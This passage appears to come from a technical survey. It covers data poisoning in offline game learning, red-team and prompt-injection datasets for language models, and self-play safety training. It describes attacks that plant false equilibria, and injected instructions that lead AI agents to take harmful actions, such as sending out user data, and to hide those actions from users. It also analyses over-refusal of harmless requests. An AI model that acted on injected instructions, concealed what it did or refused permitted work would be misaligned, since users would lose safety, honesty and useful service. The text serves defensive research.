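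Altered records can distort the average payoff most in the rarest cell. If a cell makes up a share m of the log, altering a share t of the log can change that cell's average by as much as t/m. In the company's log, 110 changes, or 2.2% of the records, are enough to rewrite every record of a watched VPN under attack. If all four cells were equally common, the same 110 changes could move a single average by no more than 0.022/0.25 = 0.088. Full coverage therefore limits the damage as long as no cell is rare.

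*Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) extends this reasoning to linear games with D features. The tamperer sees the whole log and may replace a share t of the records with anything. No method can guarantee a Nash gap below order HDt. Unlike ordinary sampling error, this part of the gap does not shrink as the log grows.

Nika and colleagues modify Zhong and colleagues' pessimistic algorithm by replacing ordinary regression with methods that tolerate outliers. They also enlarge the bonus where coverage is not full. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* covers preference logs with n players. Its method fits payoffs to the labels, discarding the comparisons that fit worst, and then searches for the joint policy with the smallest estimated gap. The table shows the part of the gap that tampering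 causes, omitting constants and most coverage coefficients.

| Log | What the tamperer may change | Coverage | Gap caused by tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | Anything | Full, even after tampering | H²Dt |
| Payoffs | Only payoffs and next states | Unilateral | H²Dt |
| Payoffs | Anything | Unilateral, before tampering | H²D^(3/2)√t |
| Preferences | Anything | Full, before tampering | nH·exp(H)·t, times a slowly growing factor |
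| Preferences | Anything | Unilateral, before tampering | nH^(5/2)D^(3/4)√t |

The bound contains √t, where t is the share of altered records. If t is 1%, √t is 10%, and halving the damage means cutting the number of altered records to a quarter. The square root arises because a share t of badly wrong records adds an amount of order t to the mean squared error, and so of order √t to the typical error. The tamperer may also target the few records that provide the coverage.

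For the two-shift security game with a separate feature for each of its eight combinations of state and actions, the bounds for payoff logs are 0.32 with full coverage and about 9 with unilateral coverage at t = 1%. The second bound guarantees nothing, because the defender can never score more than 2.

The rate improves if no situation has a feature vector of nearly zero length. Nika and colleagues show that the damage under unilateral coverage is then proportional to t again, although the dependence on D becomes worse. Small tabular games meet this condition because each cell has its own feature of length 1. The enlarged bonus for a cell then grows in proportion to t/m, as in the example above. It is still open whether the square root can be avoided in general, according to *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*.

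That paper's result for full coverage is also weaker than its summary suggests. The summary describes the damage as almost proportional to t, but the theorem multiplies t by exp(H), which is about 22,000 for a ten-step game. Long episodes can differ so much in total payoff that raters almost always prefer the same one, which makes the size of the difference hard to infer from their labels.

Both of its methods for finding a Nash equilibrium must examine every joint policy. A faster version looks instead for a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which the players may coordinate through a shared random signal and none of them gains by deciding in advance to ignore it. Under unilateral coverage, the damage from tampering is still of order √t. In a two-player zero-sum game, this change of goal makes little difference, because each player's part of an exact coarse correlated equilibrium is also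 a Nash equilibrium policy.

Without full coverage, the learner must also know how much tampering to expect. Nika and colleagues prove that any method that succeeds on clean logs but isn't given the amount of tampering, t, can fail however small t is. For any such method, there are two games and a tampered log for which the method has a Nash gap of at least 1/2 in one of the games, with probability at least 1/4. The method fails because succeeding on clean data requires eventually trusting rare records, which a tamperer can supply.

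### Planting a false equilibrium

Someone who tampers with a log may want a particular outcome, not just a bad one. *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* (2023) shows that, under mild conditions, the tamperer can make both players adopt any chosen pair of policies as their equilibrium. To guarantee this, the tamperer has to make that pair the only equilibrium of the altered game, so the paper derives conditions under which a zero-sum Markov game has a unique equilibrium.

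The 110 altered records do this on a small scale. In the resulting table, the only equilibrium is for the defender to watch mail while the attacker targets the VPN. A company that computed both players' policies from this log would find a Nash gap of zero and see nothing wrong.

*Reward Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies an attacker who can change only the logged rewards and tries to make policies of the attacker's choice dominant strategies. It assumes the log has full coverage and argues that effective poisoning requires it. The attack in the 2023 paper aims for an equilibrium instead and does not need full coverage.

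In a one-step game where each player has ten actions, a tamperer who wants to make an action dominant must control all 100 cells of the payoff table, because a dominant action must be best against everything the opponent might do. To create a false equilibrium at a single cell, the tamperer needs to control only the 19 cells in that cell's row and column. It is enough to make the cell the strict maximum of its column and the strict minimum of its row, since a zero-sum game can then have no other equilibrium, whatever the remaining payoffs are. Likewise, an honest learner needs only the row and column of the true equilibrium.

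## What a fixed red-team dataset covers

In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a language model misbehave so that its developers can find weaknesses. The developers keep these attempts to test and train later models. The saved attempts are a logged dataset in which the red-teamers are the attackers and the model is the defender. The log has no record of what would have followed a different prompt or reply.

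| Term in the theory | Counterpart in red-team data |
|---|---|
| State | The conversation or task so far, including the available tools and their results |
| Attacker's action | A prompt, or text planted in something the model will read |
| Defender's action | A reply or a tool call |
| Payoff | Labels for harm and usefulness |
| Behaviour policy | The red-teamers of the time, and the older model they attacked |

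The red-teamers determine which attacks the log contains, while the older model determines the replies and how conversations continue. Either part of this behaviour policy can go out of date without the other. Cui and Du proved their theorems for games with fixed rules and correct payoffs, so applying them to red-team data is an inference.

Researchers must choose how much text counts as one action. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) treats each token, a word or part of a word, as an action. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, treat a whole message as one action, and a reward model scores each pair of prompt and reply from −1 to 1. Using messages instead of tokens shortens the game but raises the number of possible actions at each step from a limited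 number to an astronomical one.

### Two competition datasets

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else, such as an email, a file or a web page. Each of the 41 scenarios fixed the user's task, the conversation so far, the location of the planted text and the harmful action the attacker had to cause. In the theory's terms, the log covers 41 starting states and many attacks on each.

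Participants could read the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. So three-quarters of the chats have no verdict, although participants presumably submitted the ones that looked successful.

In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if it passed two checks. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model checked whether the agent's final reply hid this from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its reported failure rate is 8.5% because its reply hid the action in only about half of those cases. Training a defender to avoid the harmful action altogether would therefore require relabeling the data. Neither check measures how well the agent did the user's own task.

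*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier, much larger competition that ran from March to April 2025. The competition also included direct attacks, in which the attacker talks to the model, and multi-turn conversations.

| | *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models attacked | 22 | 13 |
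| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1,800,000 | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Type of attack | Direct and indirect | Indirect, one turn |
| Labels | Automated judges, with human review on appeal | Program check and language-model judge |

In the 2025 competition, direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect ones in 27.1%. The overall success rate, 12.7%, therefore depends heavily on how many sessions of each kind participants ran.

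### Average failure and worst-case failure

Developers usually report an attack success rate averaged over the logged attacks. Suppose a model always resists 99.9% of the attacks in a log, and the other 0.1% belong to one family that succeeds 90% of the time. The average success rate is 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.09%, but an attacker who uses only that family succeeds 90% of the time.

The concentrability coefficient connects the two figures. For a fixed model,

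failure rate against an attacker ≤ C × average failure rate on the log.

Here C is the ratio of how often the attacker uses an attack to how often it appears in the log, so it is 1/0.001 = 1,000, and 1,000 × 0.09% is exactly 90%. A low average is therefore reassuring only if C is small. Testing the model on 1,000 attacks drawn at random from the log would not reliably reveal the problem either, since there is a 41% chance of finding no failures.

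Rare families also provide few examples to learn from. In a log of 100,000 dialogues, a family with a 0.01% share has about ten examples. Even if the model handled all ten, its true failure rate on that family could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If this family is the rarest cell, the other 99,990 dialogues don't improve the guarantee in Cui and Du's bound for full coverage.

Failures can also be rare because a model fails only occasionally on the same prompt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a prompt's elicitation probability p as the chance that one sampled reply shows the unwanted behaviour. The largest p among n prompts is the worst-query risk. The chance of at least one failure when each prompt gets one reply is the aggregate risk:

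aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If each prompt has a 0.1% chance of causing a failure, a test of 100 prompts has about a 10% chance of showing one, while 10,000 prompts in real use would almost certainly produce at least one.

Jones and colleagues forecast the risk of a large deployment by extrapolating from the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test. 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value when they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk for 90,000. The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution and that attackers do not adapt, so it can correct for a small sample but not for attacks missing from the test distribution.

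Attack success also depends on the number of attempts. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested five harmful tasks on an AI agent. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attack had had a 57% chance on each independent attempt, almost all would have succeeded within 25. The actual rate of 80% suggests that the 57% average combined attacks that nearly always worked with others that hardly ever did.

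### Where coverage fails

A fixed dataset leaves out attacks that nobody tried. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes an "enormous space of possible natural language attacks", and a few people can determine which ones enter a log. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 very similar successful attacks, all contributed by one participant, that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and involved nine models. Without that participant, the log might have contained little sign of a weakness that many models share.

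Dataset makers also limit coverage when they decide what counts as harm. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with researchers who build and reuse these datasets. One team collected social stigmas to test and then kept the ones that seemed reasonable to them and to people living in the US. Researchers who reuse a dataset often inherit its categories.

Even a large dataset can miss attacks. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) contains more than 460,000 submissions from two phases of a contest, all aimed at one simulated email assistant. In the second phase, no attack succeeded against GPT-4o-mini when all the defences were active. This is strong evidence that the combined defences stop the attacks participants submitted, but much weaker evidence that they would stop attacks the participants did not think of.

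A log records the payoff only for replies a model gave. If the logged model nearly always refused a certain request, the log can't show whether a careful partial answer would have been safe and useful.

The same gap affects guard models, which are separate classifiers that check prompts and replies for harm. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examined two of their training sets and found that replies to harmful prompts were almost always labeled "unharmful" if they contained refusal wording. A guard can then learn to treat the wording itself as a sign of safety. Another dataset, Aegis2, includes synthetic examples of other kinds of safe replies, such as redirecting the user to a harmless topic.

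A log collected with an old model may contain every opening prompt many times and still lack the later conversation states where a new model is most likely to fail. Suppose the old model gave partial answers to 1% of a certain kind of prompt, while the new model does so half the time. Three partial answers in a row would occur in one in a million dialogues with the old model, so a log of 100,000 would probably contain none. With the new model, and an attacker who keeps asking, they would occur in one in eight.

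Dziemian and colleagues' data can't fill this gap, because each attack had only one turn. The conversation before the attack could be long, but the organisers wrote it in advance.

**New tools and abilities.** A chatbot that gains access to email or a command line can enter states and take actions that no earlier log contains. CAISI found gaps of this kind in AgentDojo, a public test set for agents. CAISI gave the agent command-line access and added harmful tasks, such as running an untrusted program and sending large amounts of a user's data to a stranger, and frequently got the agent to carry them out. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) also warn in *GPT-Red* that each new ability gives attackers more to target, while red-team datasets remain limited in size.

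A fixed red-team dataset doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the deployed model. The logged attackers were looking for the old model's weaknesses, which may differ from those that real attackers can find in the new one. In CAISI's tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, but attacks that red-teamers developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had not used during development. These attacks also worked in three other simulated workplaces.

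Attacks that beat weak models are particularly poor evidence about strong ones. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models. Of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, none succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time. A developer who tested a robust new model only on attacks that had beaten a weak older one could easily get a failure rate near zero.

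Some forms of adaptation add less. *AgentRedBench* (2026) found that letting an automated attacker adapt raised its success rate by 8.3 percentage points. About 65% of the attacker's successful attacks worked on the first attempt, before it could react to a failure.

A log also becomes outdated as attackers invent new methods, even if they are not targeting the particular defence. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The share it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% on jailbreaks from the following nine months of 2023. The attackers did not know about the detector, so these figures do not include deliberate attempts to evade it.

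### Single-turn attacks

If the exchange ends after one prompt and one reply, there are no later states to cover. The model also moves second, so its reply can depend on the prompt, whereas the company must choose which entrance to watch before the attack arrives.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, point out that if the model can choose its reply to each prompt independently, the best reply to a prompt doesn't depend on how often attackers send it. The defender can then treat each prompt as a separate problem and doesn't need to randomise to keep the attacker guessing.

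Under the theory, one-sided coverage then requires a known good reply to every possible prompt. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of prompt and 20 kinds of reply, which makes 20,000 possible pairs. The defender needs records of only 1,000 pairs, one good reply for each kind of prompt. If it had to choose its reply before seeing the prompt, and its most robust policy mixed five replies, it would need records of 5,000 pairs. Seeing the prompt first reduces how many replies the log must contain for each prompt, but the log must still cover every kind of prompt.

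A successful attack shows that one reply was bad, but not which reply would have been good. Other models can sometimes supply a good one. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their collection of attacks, Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 97.5% of them. Its responses could serve as examples of good replies, provided someone checks that they are useful as well as safe. Developers can also write demonstrations, but a policy trained to imitate them has no guarantee on prompts they don't cover.

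Refusal is another possible good reply, and it is the basis of a theorem by Liu and colleagues. They assume that a refusal always scores 0, meaning "safe but low-quality", and that a negative score means harm. They then prove that a defender at a Nash equilibrium gives a safe reply to every prompt:

1. The defender can always refuse, so the value of the game is at least 0.
2. If some prompt led to a negative score, an attacker could send it every time and push the payoff below 0.
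3. That would contradict the equilibrium, in which no attacker can push the payoff below the value.

The theorem describes a defender that has already reached equilibrium, with safety measured by the reward model. It does not show that a fixed log is enough to find such a defender.

### Refusal as the pessimistic choice

If a refusal always scores 0, a pessimistic learner needs no records of refusals, but it needs evidence that any other reply is better before choosing it. The following table shows what such a learner would do if a useful answer scored 1 and a harmful one −1. The learner subtracts a simplified margin of 2/√n from each estimated score, where n is the number of records, and no estimate may go below −1.

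| Kind of request | Records of a full answer | Average payoff | Low estimate | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.96 | Answer |
| Questions about lab results | 100 | 0.95 | 0.75 | Answer |
| Unusual but harmless biology questions | 3 | 1.00 | −0.15 | Refuse |
| Requests for dangerous instructions | 400 | −0.90 | −1.00 | Refuse |
| Requests with no records | 0 | None | −1.00 | Refuse |

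The third row shows over-refusal. All three recorded answers were useful, but three are too few to rule out harm, so the learner refuses and gives up a full point every time someone asks such a question. This is what the earlier analysis called forgone value. With five equally good records, the low estimate would be above 0 and the learner would answer.

A worst-case standard does not penalise this caution. If refusal is the best reply to at least one request, the value of the game is 0. A model that refuses everything also guarantees 0, so its exploitability is 0. Liu and colleagues avoid this outcome by including harmless prompts in training and penalising the model for refusing them. An attacker can then win by making a harmless prompt look dangerous. Under this scoring, refusal is the pessimistic choice for an unfamiliar prompt only if the designers treat a harmful answer as worse than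 an unnecessary refusal.

In one experiment in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), safety training with a general set of harmless examples raised refusals on a harmless benchmark from 10% to 67%. The model had learned to associate refusal with innocent features of the harmful training prompts. Using 248 harmless prompts with those same features balanced safety and helpfulness much better than using about 22,000 general ones. This fits the coverage theory well, since the useful examples were those closest to the boundary between harmful and harmless requests.

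Developers of commercial models face the same choice. Claude Fable 5 passes certain biology questions to a less capable model, which is a milder fallback than refusing. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw such fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, and another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) announced an update that reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose "a wider safety margin" because the model had greater cyber capabilities, and accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless uses while it worked to improve the classifiers.

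The resemblance to pessimistic learning is an interpretation, and there is no indication that Anthropic calculates its margins this way.

Refusal is also not always a safe default. An agent that stops halfway through a payment or a software update may leave things worse than if it had never started. And a model can refuse an unfamiliar attack only if it detects that the attack is unfamiliar. If it mistakes a harmful request for an everyday question, it applies the first row of the table and answers.

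### Where the analogy breaks

**The attacker's and defender's payoffs are only partly opposed.** Paulus and colleagues call safety games "inherently nonzero-sum". If the attacker's reward were the negative of the defender's, the attacker could win by making the model produce gibberish, which is neither useful nor a proper way of declining. Real attackers usually want something specific, such as data or instructions. Paulus and colleagues therefore train the attacker by rewarding it for getting the model to comply with harmful requests and to deflect harmless ones.

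Despite this objection, a policy that guarantees the defender a certain payoff against every possible attacker still does so, whatever the attackers want. But the Nash gap and the attacker's half of the equilibrium lose their usual meaning, and a defender that prepares for the worst case may give up usefulness to stop attacks that nobody has a reason to attempt.

Most users, moreover, are not attackers. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, collected 279,000 attacks from a game in which players try to extract a password from a language model. They model attackers and ordinary users separately and score a defence as

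(1 − λ) × security + λ × usefulness,

where the developer chooses λ between 0 and 1. Security can be the share of attackers who fail, and usefulness the share of ordinary sessions that finish without a block. Blocking everything scores 1 for security and 0 for usefulness. Compared with a defence that stops 95% of attackers and lets 98% of users finish, blocking everything wins only if λ is below about 0.05. A log of attacks alone is not enough to make this comparison, because it contains no ordinary users.

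**The attack space is open-ended.** The theorems assume a complete list of actions, but no log can contain every prompt, since a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ sequences of 20 words. Grouping prompts into families makes the numbers manageable, as in the examples with shares of 0.1% and 0.01%. But this assumes that the same kind of reply works for a whole family. If it doesn't, handling ten examples won't protect against the rest. A new family would also be missing from the list.

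**The labels are noisy.** In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight common evaluators to the same 1,040 replies from two models. The measured attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the evaluator and the model. All eight evaluators agreed on 928 replies, nearly all of which were failed attacks. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies that a human annotator had labelled as successes.

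Some of the disagreement came from different definitions of harm, and some from mistakes. One evaluator flagged 34 replies from Llama 3 that the annotator had not counted as successes, and 32 of them were refusals. The success rate also depended on the cutoff. When a language model rated replies from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%. The human labels came from one person, so Wan and colleagues treat them as a reference point and not as the truth.

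As with tampered records, pessimism does not correct labeling errors, which do the most damage in rare families. If 5% of labels are wrong, a family with ten examples has a 40% chance of containing at least one wrong label.

**The guarantees depend on generalisation that nobody has bounded.** Training a language model on one prompt changes its replies to many others, so single-turn attacks no longer separate into independent problems. These changes can help, as when a model learns from a few examples to resist a whole family of attacks, or they can cause over-refusal.

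Applying Zhang and colleagues' coefficient C_F to a chatbot requires knowing how much prediction errors could grow over all the prompts an attacker might write, and nobody has such a figure for a large language model.

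## Experiments with fixed data and with adversaries that adapt

Small card games allow a clean test of the theory because a computer can calculate the best response to a learned policy and measure its exploitability. With a language model, researchers can only attack the trained model and count how many attacks succeed, so a better attacker might still do more damage than any they tried.

### Poker logs with different mixtures of play

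Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Equilibrium Finding*, made logs of several small games with hidden information, including two simplified forms of poker called Kuhn and Leduc. Hidden cards put these games outside the Markov games of the earlier theorems, but the coverage problem is similar. They used four kinds of log:

- Expert logs, in which every player follows an equilibrium policy.
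- Random logs, in which players choose every available action equally often.
- Hybrid logs, which mix expert and random games in different proportions.
- Learning logs, which contain the games that an equilibrium-finding algorithm played while it was still improving.

An expert log has single-policy coverage, and a long enough random log has full coverage.

Two learning methods used these logs. Behaviour cloning copies the logged players. The model-based method trains a neural network to predict the next state and the payoffs, then solves the predicted game. The network also makes predictions for situations missing from the log, and the method uses these predictions as if they were correct.

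In two-player Kuhn and Leduc poker, cloning did well on expert logs and worse as the share of random play increased, while the model-based method did best on random logs and less well on expert ones. Larger logs helped the model-based method but made little difference to cloning. In Kuhn poker, two equilibrium solvers gave almost the same results, which suggests that the accuracy of the learned model limited performance.

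Li and colleagues also tried two offline methods designed for a single decision-maker. Neither came close to an equilibrium on any mixture, probably because such methods optimise each player's policy separately, as if the opponent would keep playing as in the log.

The mixtures change how thinly the log covers situations rather than which situations it can contain. If 10% of the games are random, every situation comes up at least a tenth as often as in a fully random log, so the concentrability coefficient is at most ten times as large. None of the logs was designed to have only unilateral coverage, so the experiment does not test the boundary that Cui and Du's theorem describes.

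The paper's final method averages the cloned policy and the model-based one. It tries 11 weightings, from pure cloning to purely model-based, and keeps the one with the lowest exploitability in the real game. Li and colleagues report that the combination did better than either method alone, though the best weighting could hardly do worse, since the 11 options include both pure methods. A learner with only a log could not choose the weighting this way, because measuring exploitability requires access to the real game.

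The model-based results were less stable with more than two players. The solver is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium in such games, so the log may not be the cause of a poor result.

### Why a learned model can fail under unilateral coverage

Li and colleagues prove that unilateral coverage is not enough for their model-based method. This seems to contradict the guarantee for pessimistic learning, but the two results concern different algorithms. The following table adapts their example to show how a defender can be misled:

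| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| a₂ | 0.5 | 0 (not in the log) |

The pair (a₁, b₁) is an equilibrium with a value of 0.5. The log contains the whole row of a₁ and the whole column of b₁, so it has unilateral coverage. Suppose the network learns the three logged payoffs perfectly and predicts 1 for the missing payoff. In the predicted game, a₂ also guarantees 0.5, and it does better than a₁ against b₂. A solver may therefore return a₂. In the real game, an attacker responds with b₂ and the defender gets 0, so the exploitability of a₂ is 0.5.

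A pessimistic learner fills the missing cell with 0 when it chooses the defender's policy. Its low estimate is then 0 for a₂ and still 0.5 for a₁, so it picks a₁. Both learners have the same data, but the pessimistic one does not rely on the unknown payoff.

The failure depends on a tie. If a₂'s payoff against b₁ were 0.4, the attacker could limit any defender who switches to a₂ to 0.4 by playing b₁, and no guess about the missing cell could make a₂ part of an equilibrium. Li and colleagues prove that unilateral coverage is enough if the game described by the log has only one equilibrium. Near-ties can still cause problems in practice, because a small error in the recorded payoffs can make the second-best action look best.

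They conclude that their method needs full coverage in the general case, and they leave a method that can handle several equilibria to future work. Pessimistic Nash Value Iteration can handle several equilibria in Markov games with visible states.

### Known attacks and new adversaries in Go

Go provides a test on a much larger scale. Researchers had found that KataGo, a program far stronger than any human player, loses to simple strategies that involve circular groups of stones. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences: training on hand-made positions that contain the attack, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different network architecture.

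Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood adversaries trained afterwards to beat the defended program. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same circular pattern, so even many examples of that pattern did not cover all its variations. The repeated rounds also show that alternating between attack and defence does not by itself produce a robust policy.

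### Three ways to supply a language model with attacks

Experiments on language models use three sources of training attacks, which are easy to confuse:

- A fixed set of prompts, which the defender sees again and again.
- A frozen attacker, a model that keeps writing new prompts but never changes its way of writing them.
- An adapting attacker, which trains alongside the defender and learns from its successes.

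Replacing a fixed set of prompts with a frozen attacker adds fresh prompts. Only comparing a frozen attacker with an adapting one isolates the effect of adaptation, which changes how likely each prompt is and therefore which attacks the defender sees.

Self-RedTeam (Liu and colleagues), AdvGame (Paulus and colleagues) and MAGIC (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) all use an attacker that adapts. In each, the attacker rewrites plain requests from the public dataset WildJailbreak to try to get a harmful answer to a harmful request and a refusal of a harmless one.

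| | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The same model as the defender, in another role | A separate model | A separate model, first trained on examples of 20 rewriting strategies |
| Training | Both roles together | Both models together | The models take turns, 15 steps each |
| Defenders | Five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters | Two models with 7 and 8 billion | Three models with 7 to 14 billion |
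| Judge during training | A classifier that labels each prompt and reply | A language model that compares two replies | A classifier that labels each reply |

All three tested a 7-billion-parameter model from the Qwen2.5 family. The table shows its results before and after training, in per cent:

| Test | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 86.4 → 48.9 | 69.6 → 8.5 | 70.1 → 19.8 |
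| Attack success, HarmBench | 27.8 → 16.1 | 31.6 → 4.7 | 36.3 → 5.5 |
| Attack success, DAN | 39.0 → 22.2 | 36.3 → 10.3 | 32.7 → 4.3 |
| Disguised harmless requests answered | 99.2 → 97.9 | 100 → 94.4 | 99.2 → 96.8 |
| General answers preferred to a reference model's | 33.4 → 34.9 | 29.9 → 27.6 | 33.7 → 33.2 |

WildJailbreak's test prompts are disguised harmful requests from the same dataset as the training requests. The HarmBench attacks used here were computed in advance against other models. DAN is a collection of prompts that tell the model to act as if it had no rules.

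This model lost little usefulness, but some others lost more. After AdvGame training, the share of disguised harmless requests that Llama 3.1 8B answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9%. MAGIC lowered the preference score of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 38.1% to 31.0%.

The columns are not directly comparable, because the teams used different judges and sometimes different settings. Paulus et al. and Wen et al. both retested the published Self-RedTeam version of this model. On WildJailbreak they confirmed a large improvement, to 41.1% and 44.2%. On DAN they found almost no improvement. The figure stayed at 36.3% in one test and went from 32.7% to 32.3% in the other.

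Computing budgets also differed. Each AdvGame run could use 16 GPUs for up to 48 hours, or 768 GPU-hours. A Self-RedTeam run typically took two to four hours on four GPUs of the same type, or 8 to 16 GPU-hours. Longer training may therefore partly explain AdvGame's lower attack success, and comparisons within each paper are more informative than comparisons between them.

### Fixed prompts compared with self-play

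Liu and colleagues trained a second set of defenders on a fixed set of prompts. Both kinds of defender also practised on the original model's own answers to harmless prompts, to keep them useful. Each cell below gives the attack success rate after training on fixed prompts, followed by the rate after self-play, in per cent:

| Model | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 65.5 / 53.9 | 19.3 / 17.8 | 32.8 / 33.0 |
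| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.6 / 48.9 | 15.9 / 16.1 | 21.4 / 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.5 / 37.2 | 8.4 / 6.4 | 10.4 / 10.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9 / 21.4 | 13.7 / 14.4 | 23.0 / 23.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with its safety training removed | 43.2 / 24.0 | 26.0 / 22.1 | 45.2 / 39.6 |

Self-play did better than training on fixed prompts on WildJailbreak with every model. It had no advantage on DAN with four of the five models, and the results on HarmBench were mixed. Training on fixed prompts therefore generalised about as well as self-play to two of the three kinds of attack. The Llama version without safety training was an exception, improving more with self-play on all three tests. Self-play also made it more cautious. It answered 80.6% of disguised harmless requests, compared with 89.4% after training on fixed prompts.

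The pattern fits the idea that coverage matters most for attacks like those in training. The self-play attacker rewrites WildJailbreak requests, so its prompts are probably closer to WildJailbreak's disguised test prompts than to those in the other two collections.

However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of adaptation. The fixed set appears to have contained only plain requests, while a quarter of the self-play prompts were rewritten harmful requests and another quarter were rewritten harmless ones. A fixed set that included rewritten requests might have worked as well as self-play. Self-play also used 50% more training samples, and without the extra practice on harmless prompts it took 44% to 48% longer.

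More of the same fixed prompts would probably not have closed the gap on WildJailbreak. The defenders trained on them soon gave almost no harmful replies during training, so they had little left to learn from plain requests and needed more varied ones. This is an inference from the training curves, since the paper has no run with 50% more fixed prompts.

Self-play had a larger advantage when training left out the practice on harmless prompts. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, attack success on DAN was 12.4% with fixed prompts and 5.8% with self-play, and on HarmBench 13.2% and 7.6%. Both versions also gave worse general answers, as their preference scores fell from 33.4% to 22.9% with fixed prompts and 20.7% with self-play.

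Another result for fixed data comes from a rival defence called circuit breaking, which trains a model on a fixed collection of examples to disrupt the internal activity behind harmful replies. Liu and colleagues compared it with self-play on Llama 3.1 8B:

| | Original model | Circuit breaking | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 67.5% | 31.2% | 19.2% |
| Attack success, HarmBench | 25.9% | 10.5% | 13.8% |
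| Attack success, DAN | 54.0% | 5.0% | 21.3% |
| Harmless requests with alarming wording answered | 92.4% | 93.6% | 94.8% |
| General answers preferred to a reference model's | 24.7% | 25.7% | 22.0% |

Circuit breaking with fixed data beat self-play on two of the three attack tests and kept the model at least as useful. It hardly changed the results on the Qwen model, where attack success on WildJailbreak was 86.4% before and 86.5% after. So how far a fixed dataset generalises depends heavily on the training method and the model, and the coverage coefficients for tabular games do not measure either.

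### Frozen and adapting attackers

Paulus and colleagues made a cleaner comparison. Their frozen attacker learned to write prompts in the required format but not to make them more effective. It went on producing fresh prompts, so the main difference from full AdvGame was whether the attacker improved. The table also includes two other changes to the method, each made with an adapting attacker:

| Qwen2.5 7B, attack success in per cent | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
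|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Frozen attacker | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Adapting attacker (full AdvGame) | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Judge scores each reply separately | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| No averaging of recent model versions | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

The frozen attacker alone achieved between 82% and 99% of the reduction in attack success. Letting the attacker adapt reduced the remaining failures, halving those on WildJailbreak. Scores for instruction following and general answers were almost the same with either attacker.

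Two design choices in AdvGame mattered more than adaptation. Its judge compares pairs of replies, which Paulus and colleagues consider harder to exploit than separate scores. AdvGame also generates its training games with a running average of recent model versions, which makes training steadier. Training against an adapting attacker without either of these produced a weaker defender than training against the frozen attacker with both. Comparing a complete joint-training system with an older method can therefore make gains from other design choices look like gains from adaptation.

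Wen and colleagues ran a similar comparison for MAGIC and got a different pattern:

| Qwen2.5 7B, in per cent | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Disguised harmless requests answered | Harmless requests with alarming wording answered | General answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
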